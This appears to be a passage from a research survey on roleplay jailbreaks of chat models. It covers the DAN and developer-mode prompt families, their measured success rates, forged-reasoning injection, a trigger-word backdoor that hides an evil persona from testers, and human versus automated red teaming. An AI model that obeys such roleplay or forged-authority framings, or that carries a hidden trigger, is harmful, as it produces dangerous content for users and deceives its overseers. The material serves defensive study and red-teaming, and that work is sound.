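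OpenAI's later statements mostly support Christiano. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users had early access. He said the company knew before the release that jailbreaking was possible. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said jailbreaks were not something they had "completely missed". But neither mentioned roleplay, and the interview was published in March 2023, when it was easy to say that the attacks had been no surprise.

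Agarwal also explained why the test results had not delayed the release. The testers had found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5, the older model on which OpenAI had built ChatGPT, produced them too. This reasoning is based on how harmful the outputs were, not on the techniques used to get them. If OpenAI believed that the worst outputs were already available elsewhere, a new technique for getting them would not have changed its decision, and it had little reason to list techniques carefully.

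According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees who were not directly involved in ChatGPT's launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. They could still have tested the model earlier without knowing its release date.

Dated records from before the release would settle the matter if they listed the kinds of attack that testers had tried, how often each worked, and what the staff expected the public to find. Yudkowsky suggested that a company could publish cryptographic hashes of its most effective attacks. A hash is a short string computed from a text, which does not reveal the text but lets anyone check later that it has not changed. If OpenAI had published a hash of a description of roleplay attacks on 30 November, it could have released the description a week later and proved that it had known about them.

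Reports by GPT-4's testers would also help show whether OpenAI knew about roleplay attacks before it released ChatGPT, because the testing had begun by then. The entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 in autumn 2022, has described his work on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If the testers reported roleplay attacks by November, OpenAI knew about such attacks, though perhaps not how well they would work on ChatGPT.

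### How the prompts circulated

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first large study of shared jailbreaks, *Do Anything Now*. They collected prompts from three sections of Reddit, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They relied mainly on users' tags to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.925.

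The original study, which ran to May 2023, found 666 jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording, measuring similarity by how many single-character changes it would take to turn one prompt into another. This gave 74 groups, which they call communities. Each community is a family of copied and edited texts, so the number of distinct techniques may differ from 74.

Shen and colleagues do not report what share of the prompts used roleplay, but they describe the eight largest families, which together hold 196 prompts, or 29% of the total. The most distinctive words of each family include the name of a character or a mode, which suggests roleplay. The largest family, with 43 prompts, contains DAN and its close variants. Another puts ChatGPT into a "developer mode", a third asks for a foul-mouthed character without morals, and a fourth has two characters, one of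 whom contradicts the other. Some of the 196 prompts may not be roleplay, but many of the other 470 may be, so the true share could be much higher than 29%.

Many prompts also combined roleplay with other techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Roleplay was common among the harmless prompts too, so a filter that blocked every request to play a character would have blocked a lot of normal use.

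To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted. They chose three prompts from each of the eight largest families: the earliest, the latest and the one most similar to the rest. They asked all 390 questions five times with each of the 24 prompts, making 46,800 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question. The table gives the success rates on two of the five models.

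| How they asked | GPT-3.5, all 13 uses | GPT-3.5, illegal activity | GPT-4, all 13 uses | GPT-4, illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a jailbreak | 41.0% | 5.3% | 44.2% | 1.3% |
| With a jailbreak, on average | 70.8% | 52.8% | 68.9% | 52.1% |
| With the most effective jailbreak | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

The averages across all 13 uses make the jailbreaks look more necessary than they were. Those uses included political lobbying and legal advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. The figures for illegal activity are more informative because both models refused nearly all of those questions when asked directly.

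Two roleplay prompts, one from the developer-mode family and one from the foul-mouthed-character family, reached a success rate of about 0.99 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both had been online for more than 100 days, so anyone who wanted a highly effective attack on the tested versions could have copied one. Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so their results do not show that OpenAI left ChatGPT open to these prompts for 100 days.

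The updated paper from May 2024 extends the collection to December 2023, with 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, in 131 communities. It identifies five prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these prompts had been online for over 240 days. Both models tested are now long out of date.

The update also covers the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, in which OpenAI had improved its defences. About 71% of the prompts worked against it less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 1% of the words raised their success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% to 85.7%. The new safeguard seems to have been better at detecting particular texts than at detecting the technique. Similarly, in December 2022 the shorter mode instruction had stopped working while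 the longer one still worked.

### What the public had that paid testers lacked

The most obvious difference from Anthropic's test was the number of people. According to the account Willison quotes, ChatGPT had a million users within five days, about 3,000 times as many as took part in the test. The highest guess in a betting pool among OpenAI's employees had been 100,000 in the first week. Even if only one user in a thousand tried to break the model, that would be 1,000 people, about three times as many as in Anthropic's test.

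The number of people searching for attacks matters most when few people would think of an attack but anyone could use it. About 50 workers had written most of the attacks in Anthropic's red teaming, whereas Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from 803 accounts, 632 of which had shared only one. A public search can draw on people who have one good idea and never contribute again.

Members of the public could also spend far longer than the few minutes Anthropic's workers spent on each conversation. In the updated study, 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each.

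ChatGPT users also had different reasons for attacking the model than workers paid per task did. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, described much of the activity to Fortune (2023) as "playful hacker behavior" and compared it to the hacking of phone systems in the 1950s. People playing Willison's game enjoyed trying to get past a refusal, while for workers paid per task a refusal was mostly a delay.

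Sharing may have mattered even more than the number of attackers. ChatGPT's users posted their tricks and others improved them, whereas Anthropic's workers attacked alone and could not pass on what they found. In the original study, the DAN family first appeared on one section of Reddit on 8 January 2023, and its variants had reached other sections or Discord about a month later. New families appeared on prompt-sharing websites an average of 20 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. Researchers also used the public's discoveries. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing jailbreak prompts, studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote new ones, and used the results to build an automated generator.

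The comparison between the public and paid workers is confounded because every ChatGPT user faced a model trained to refuse, while most of the attacks in Anthropic's test were on models without that training. A few hundred paid testers might well have found roleplay too if they had all attacked an RLHF model, with time to persist and a shared list of what had worked. OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-4 far more time than Anthropic's crowd had. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts, who tested the model over six months.

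The public's search for jailbreaks also leaves gaps. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks from January 2023 varied more in meaning than those from the following months, probably because users settled on what worked. People who copy a successful prompt have less reason to look for a different technique. Users also post mainly the prompts that worked, so nobody can tell from the collected prompts which other techniques failed and which were never tried.

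Some users did not want OpenAI to see their successes either. One of the eight prompt families worked especially well for generating pornography and hate speech. It appeared only on Discord, where its users asked one another to keep the prompts off public sites.

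## Why playing a character can defeat safety training

Ganguli and colleagues explained roleplay attacks only briefly, saying that they exploit the model's helpfulness. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a fuller explanation, tracing jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. Other researchers have since found patterns inside models that track which character a model is playing. By limiting one of these patterns, they cut harmful answers to roleplay attacks by nearly 60%.

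### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict, so that refusing would go against the other two. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives.

Wei and colleagues' simplest example is a harmful question with an added instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely! Here's". Opening with a cheerful phrase is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. After such an opening, a refusal would be very unusual in the text the model learned from, so the model tends to answer. GPT-4 complied with 22% of harmful requests when they used this kind of opening, and with 6% when they changed the opening to "Hello!".

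A roleplay prompt like DAN applies the same pressure several times. The user first asks the model to play a character, which is an ordinary request. The user then describes the character at length, often adding that it never apologises or gives warnings, and each of these instructions makes the usual words of a refusal less likely. Finally, the user asks for an answer that starts with the character's name. In a script or a story, the words after a character's name are that character's lines, and a character who ignores all rules is unlikely to decline politely. Wei and colleagues identify DAN's dense instructions and its name label as the parts that exploit competing objectives.

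They call the other weakness mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can have abilities that safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 could follow harmful requests written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, probably because its safety training had included nothing like them.

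Roleplay fits this pattern too, although Wei and colleagues discuss it mainly under competing objectives. Novels, scripts and forum threads teach a model to write in almost anyone's voice. If the people attacking it during safety training mostly ask blunt questions, as Anthropic's crowdworkers apparently did in 2022, the model learns to refuse those questions but may not learn to refuse the same requests when it is playing a character.

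Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove the conflict between objectives, because developers build it into the training. GPT-4's training was based on a method that, in simplified form, maximises

preference score − β × (divergence from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ are weights that the developers choose. The preference score rewards refusing a harmful request. The other two terms keep the model close to one that would continue any text, including a villain's speech. Developers can't simply drop them, since they help to keep the model's writing fluent and its abilities intact.

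### The 2023 test

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, so the developers had already worked on requests like these. They combined each request with 30 methods, including a control with no jailbreak and four popular roleplay prompts from a prompt-sharing website. They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, accurate or not.

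| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Roleplay: "AIM" character | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Roleplay: developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Roleplay: developer mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success of the fourth roleplay prompt, an evil confidant, depended partly on where the instructions appeared. It failed on every request to GPT-4 and Claude, but it worked 53% of the time when Wei and colleagues put the same character into GPT-4's system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from a developer.

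The Claude results are the most useful for understanding roleplay. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained this version to refuse harmful roleplay. Wei and colleagues report that all roleplay attacks on it failed, although their table shows one succeeding on three of the 32 requests (9%). On a second set of 317 requests, the AIM roleplay prompt worked 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude.

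Training on roleplay helped Claude v1.3 a lot, even though the model still had to balance following instructions against refusing. This suggests that roleplay had worked partly because safety training lacked examples of it, not only because of competing objectives, and that developers could close much of this gap once they knew about it.

The fix also made Claude refuse a harmless question when it was placed inside one of these roleplay prompts. Claude had apparently learned to react to the form of the prompt. The fix did not make the model safe in general, since each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one other method.

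Researchers still use the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, classifies appeals to education or research as competing objectives and uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalisation.

### The default character inside the model

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and inspect.

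Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions in that space. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether one of these directions marks the difference between a model's usual self and the characters it can play.

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five instructions for playing it and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character. The researchers discarded answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself.

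They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default self sat almost at the consultant end. To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations when fully playing other roles).

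A model high on this axis is close to its default character. The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, using the chat model's answers, they found nearly the same main directions. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Chat training may therefore build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model already knows. Lu and colleagues write that this training "only loosely tethers" the model to the assistant's part of the space.

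Researchers tested jailbreaks on three models using 1,100 pairs of persona instructions and harmful questions from an existing dataset. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without it. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant persona made harmful answers much less common. Usually the model still engaged with the question but suggested something harmless, such as organising a boycott instead of destroying equipment.

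In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end of the axis as it began to give unethical advice. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while ordinary requests for explanations moved it back toward the assistant end. After enough of these explanations, Qwen returned to its normal range and refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

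Leaving the default assistant character does not by itself make a model harmful. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an unrelated question in character and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the default assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

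### Limiting how far the model can move

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models near their default character with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. At selected layers, it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 8, then min(3, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If a roleplay prompt has pulled the position down to 2, then min(−3, 0) is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which brings the position back up to 5. The rest of the activations stay as they were.

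Lu and colleagues recorded each model's positions both as itself and in other roles, and set the limit τ at the 25th percentile of these positions, which was about the default assistant's average. They applied the limit at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few of these scores slightly.

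This is the best causal evidence for a mechanism behind roleplay attacks, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and left the prompts alone. It is an incomplete defence, since a 60% reduction from success rates of 65% to 88% would leave roughly 26% to 35% of the attacks working. The researchers also chose the setting by comparing many settings on the same kinds of tests, and they took the attacks from an existing dataset, so no attacker was trying to get round the limit. The three models were much weaker than the best of their time and did not use step-by-step reasoning.

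### A feature linked to bad characters

In a related pattern, a model trained further on bad advice in one narrow subject can start behaving badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o that had received extra training on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

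To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the badly behaved models, then raised each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and lowering it in the badly behaved models suppressed the bad behaviour.

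The same feature responds to roleplay jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' published jailbreak collection and had a model mark those that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. They compared the feature's peak activity on the marked prompts with its activity on the other jailbreaks and on 15,000 ordinary instructions.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The second figure is more informative because it suggests that the feature responds to something about the character,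 not just to jailbreak attempts in general.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 may still be impractical as a filter. A threshold that catches 90% of persona jailbreaks might also flag about 10% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, more than 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. The test was also easy, since few of the ordinary instructions would involve playing a character. A harder test would compare the jailbreaks with harmless requests to play villains.

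Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models on answers written in an evil, a flattering or a fact-inventing character, then tested how easily prompts could bring that character out. The prompts suited each character but didn't openly ask for roleplay. They succeeded 45% to 81% of the time on the retrained models and at most 1% of the time on the originals.

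In another version, Su and colleagues trained the models to show the bad character only after a trigger word. With the trigger, the evil version gave usable harmful answers 89% to 95% of the time. Without it, the models refused at least 95% of harmful requests, so a tester who did not know the word would have seen a fairly safe model. In one model, successful attacks moved activations along a direction associated with evil answers, while failed direct requests barely did, though the researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

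### Mistaking who is speaking

A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with hidden tags that mark which parts come from the system prompt, the user, outside documents or the model's own reasoning. Developers call these sources roles, a term unrelated to playing characters. The model should trust some sources more than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often identify the source by how the text sounds rather than by its tag.

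Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to a user's message. The forgery imitated the target model's private reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They tried it with 313 requests on six OpenAI models that almost always resisted standard jailbreaks. The three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time, and the other three more than 80%. The plausibility of the forged argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%.

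The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model reworded them to keep the argument but remove the target's typical way of reasoning, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect, from a model's activations, what source the model was attributing a passage to. The classifiers gave forged reasoning a 79% average probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for its real reasoning. For the reworded forgeries, the average was 29%.

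This attack does not involve a character, and Ye and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that imitate a trusted source. Some attacks that people call roleplay may still fit that description. A user who announces a "developer mode" or a "filter improvement mode" is pretending to have a developer's authority, which is different from asking the model to play a villain. Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about where a text came from could also change how a model represented it. This might help explain why announcing a mode worked in 2022, though nobody has tested those prompts in this way.

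### Where the explanations disagree

In all of these accounts, the attacker gets a harmful answer by changing the instructions around the request, the character who answers or the apparent source of the text, while the request itself remains just as harmful. In each account, safety training also leaves abilities and characters from pretraining in place, and a prompt can still bring them out.

If competing objectives are the cause, a model could correctly identify a harmful request from a user and still comply, because the pressure to follow instructions is stronger. Ye and colleagues think instead that the model misidentifies whose words it is reading. If they are right, giving refusals more weight will not solve the problem they studied, because the model will apply its rules to the wrong speaker.

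Lu and colleagues mainly measure how far a model has moved from its default character, while Wang and colleagues measure movement towards a bad one. The examples of the angel and the demon suggest that both measurements matter. Limiting how far a model can move from its default restricts harmless characters along with harmful ones, and a detector for toxic characters could miss a polite, helpful chemist with no rules.

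The studies also differ widely on how well ordinary models resist. Lu and colleagues' persona prompts worked on most attempts, but Su and colleagues' prompts almost never worked on models without the extra training. The two experiments used different models, prompts and standards for success. Su and colleagues avoided open roleplay and counted only answers that someone could act on. Lu and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to roleplay in the usual sense.

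### Countless characters, few mechanisms

Anyone can invent a new character in a minute, so testers and developers can't cover them all. For the same reason, blocking characters people have already used is a weak defence, as Shen and colleagues showed in experiments with reworded prompts.

Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompt injection. A model can resist an attack because it recognises a familiar pattern, or because it correctly identifies where the text came from. Only the second kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks. They conclude that current defences mostly depend on recognising patterns.

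Activation capping targets the mechanism, so it requires no list of characters. It checks the model's position on one axis, whatever the character is called and however the user describes it. Testers could use the same measurement to find near misses, which are prompts that the model refuses but that pull it far from its default. These prompts might succeed after a little rewording. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's position during real use as a warning sign.

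This would make roleplay much easier to cover, because testers could sample enough characters to learn how prompts move the model instead of trying every character. But the sample would have to include characters that lead the model to cause harm without moving it far along the axis. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that these exist, since many attacks still worked with the limit in place. Even a perfect defence would cover only this mechanism, and Claude v1.3 resisted roleplay but was still vulnerable to other methods.

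### How well roleplay works on recent models

Old roleplay prompts now rarely work on the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model or a fixed template disguised each request, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

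| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, one of them DAN-style roleplay | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, with role-play among the strategies | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row combines six templates, so it does not give a separate rate for roleplay, but the counts give an upper limit. Each model faced 46,956 attempts, or 7,826 per template if Franco divided them evenly. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers. Even if the DAN-style template produced all 80, that template would have worked only 1.0% of the time. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.2% for Fable 5. In Shen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the best roleplay prompts almost always worked on GPT-4.

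Newly written pretexts work better. In the second row, the attacking model rewrote each request once, using strategies such as claiming authority, posing a hypothetical or setting up a role. These rewrites succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on the earlier Fable 5. Franco describes the pretexts that worked on Fable 5.1 as plausible professional ones, such as a novelist writing a violent scene or a compliance team modelling fraud. The figures do not separate role-play from the other strategies.

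Some of the difference between the two Fable models may come from the test. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model, which may have written better pretexts. Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44% of the requests in the last two rows combined, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. This explains little of the gap in persuasion, because among requests that the models answered, the persuasive rewrites still succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. No one checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale.

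Resistance also varies a lot between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, including roleplay framings and personas in the system prompt, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 put together by experts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

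In July 2026, experts found no universal attacks against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of their 500 attacks, 385 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are for combinations of techniques, so we can't tell from them how much roleplay contributed. They may also partly reflect separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which can stop a harmful answer even when the model is playing a character.

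Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from public sources but usually rewrote them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. They write that "the underlying mechanism" is what transfers to a new attack.

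## What specialists find that ordinary testers miss

Companies often say that experts have tested a model, but "expert" can mean someone with either of two skills. Domain expertise is knowledge of a subject such as chemistry, medicine or computer security. Attack skill is knowing how to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. A toxicologist may lack attack skill, and a skilled attacker who gets a model to answer a toxicology question may not know whether the answer is right.

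OpenAI gave biosecurity specialists and AI specialists separate jobs when it tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), outside biosecurity specialists helped design the tasks and grade the results. AI specialists worked on getting the best performance from the model, partly by training the participants, who were biology experts and students.

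### Two uses of domain expertise

Domain expertise can help a tester think of an attack, because a specialist knows which questions matter in a field. It can also help the tester judge whether the model's answer is dangerous. Laypeople can overestimate or underestimate that danger.

Suppose a tester asks for a program that breaks into a bank. The model writes 200 lines of code that draw a skull on the screen, count down from ten and print "access granted". The program never contacts a bank, but a tester who can't read code might record the response as a serious failure.

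Suppose someone asks how to open a spreadsheet from a program, and the model recommends a package, a ready-made piece of code that programmers download by name. The answer looks harmless, but the package does not exist. If models keep inventing the same name, a criminal can publish malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the advice will install it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) mentions invented packages among the weaknesses that have appeared as models write more code.

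A practitioner's newsletter post, *Red-teaming*, distinguishes testing whether a model's safeguards work from testing what the model could do without them. Attack skill is enough for the first, but the second needs someone who can tell whether the information the model would otherwise refuse to give is accurate.

### Scale AI's test of practised attackers

The best-known study of skilled human testers, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about attack skill. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, published it that August. Most of their testers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. A minority had studied chemistry, biology or computer security at university.

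The testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, altered the model's internal representations. LAT trained the model to withstand disturbances to those representations, and DERTA trained it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. For each of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, a tester had 30 minutes to get an answer in an ordinary chat window. If the tester only partly succeeded, a second tester started from scratch. Reviewers checked the apparent successes, sometimes sending the request to another tester, and a GPT-4o classifier made the final check.

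Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated single-turn attacks. In the combined figure, a request counts as a success if any of the six worked.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, many turns | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |
| All automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |

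The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, so they are not directly comparable with the human ones.

People succeeded over 70% of the time against LAT and CYGNET, whose reported success rates under automated attack were in single digits. The study's headline was about this pattern, but it does not fit RR or DERTA. People broke RR only about half the time, and the automated attacks together had already succeeded on 68% of requests against DERTA. Li and colleagues released 537 successful jailbreaks containing 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five each. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn.

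The comparison changed two things at once, because the human attackers could hold a whole conversation with the model while the automated ones had a single message. Li and colleagues left out one automated method for longer conversations because its code was not yet available. The two sides also had different limits on their effort, and two of the automated methods could use the model's internal workings, which the people could not. The researchers warned against reading the results as proof that human red teaming is superior.

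Later work suggests that much of the advantage came from the extra turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts aimed at the same harms. But in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Scale's human attacks worked about as well or better when the researchers put each one into a single message, with gains of up to 17.5 percentage points. This may be because turns help most while an attacker is still looking for something that works, since each reply gives a clue about what to change, and a finished attack no longer needs those clues.

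An attack's success also depends on how much searching it is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated attacks under the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. Under those limits, some attacks lost much of their lead, and using a different judge could change the ranking again. So it is hard to say how much of the gap in Scale's study was due to human ingenuity.

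One part of the study concerns domain expertise. Li and colleagues asked the testers to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks, but lower than their rate in any of the HarmBench tests.

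Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker may need specialist knowledge to recover highly technical material. This is plausible, but the defence was also different, and the knowledge may have been harder to extract. A fair test would give the same task to biologists trained in jailbreaking and to practised attackers without biology expertise.

### People and machines on the same scenarios

Two later studies, both on prompt injection, compared people and machines more directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared over 500 people, who had entered a contest with cash prizes, with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had tried. In the automated search, a language model kept revising earlier attacks.

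At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The crowd did so well because many people worked on each scenario and only one of them had to succeed, whereas the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and fewer than one in a hundred worked against some versions of GPT-5 Mini.

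Nasr and colleagues also looked through the search's successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported stronger results for a trained attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). They took scenarios from an earlier prompt injection challenge, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people without practising on the target. GPT-Red, which could practise, did much better than both.

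GPT-Red also found forged reasoning, the attack that Ye and colleagues described independently, so an automated attacker can find a technique that is new to its developers. But Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

The same research shows why a stored collection of human attacks is a poor substitute for human attackers. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human attack from the challenge. GPT-Red still broke it in the same scenarios, though in fewer than 4% of attempts. New human attackers might have broken it too.

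Neither experiment tested domain specialists. The goals were actions such as sending an email or leaking data, and a program can usually check whether those have happened, though Nasr and colleagues needed human judges for some disputed entries. A program cannot check as easily whether an answer would help someone make a weapon or harm a patient, so the results provide little evidence about tests for those harms.

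### The specialist programmes

In early 2022, OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator, DALL·E 2 (OpenAI, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers got past the filters for sexual images with "visual synonyms", which describe things that look like the forbidden content without naming it. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

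This was a whole category of attack, and the testers found it in time. Ahmad and colleagues do not say what the testers' backgrounds were, so we can't tell whether domain expertise helped. An image expert might think of visual synonyms, but so might anyone who has had a few requests refused.

For later models, OpenAI chose specialists to suit the expected risks. It prioritised natural science, computer security and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for DALL·E 3. Scientists tested how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. Testers also found some problems without attacking the model, such as GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitating the user's voice without being asked.

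In September 2023 OpenAI set up a standing network of outside experts. It wanted people from fields including psychology, healthcare, law and education (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The selection criteria in OpenAI's 2024 response included experience in a relevant domain, while technical ability was "helpful but not required". The network therefore mainly added domain expertise, and OpenAI still needed people who were good at attacking models.

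Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's own staff generally draw up the first list of areas to test, because they know the model best. Outside experts can then add to it.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Its automated tool, PyRIT, can write prompts, run attacks and score the answers. Microsoft still relied on people to judge answers about medicine, computer security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it found language models less reliable as judges in these fields. It also needed people who understood other languages and cultures. Its team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and noted that most safety tests are in English and reflect Western settings.

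Tools also handled emotional harm poorly. In one case, Microsoft's testers examined how a chatbot replied to a user in distress. Such a reply can be harmful without containing any forbidden words, and judging it takes some idea of how a distressed person would read it. Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests.

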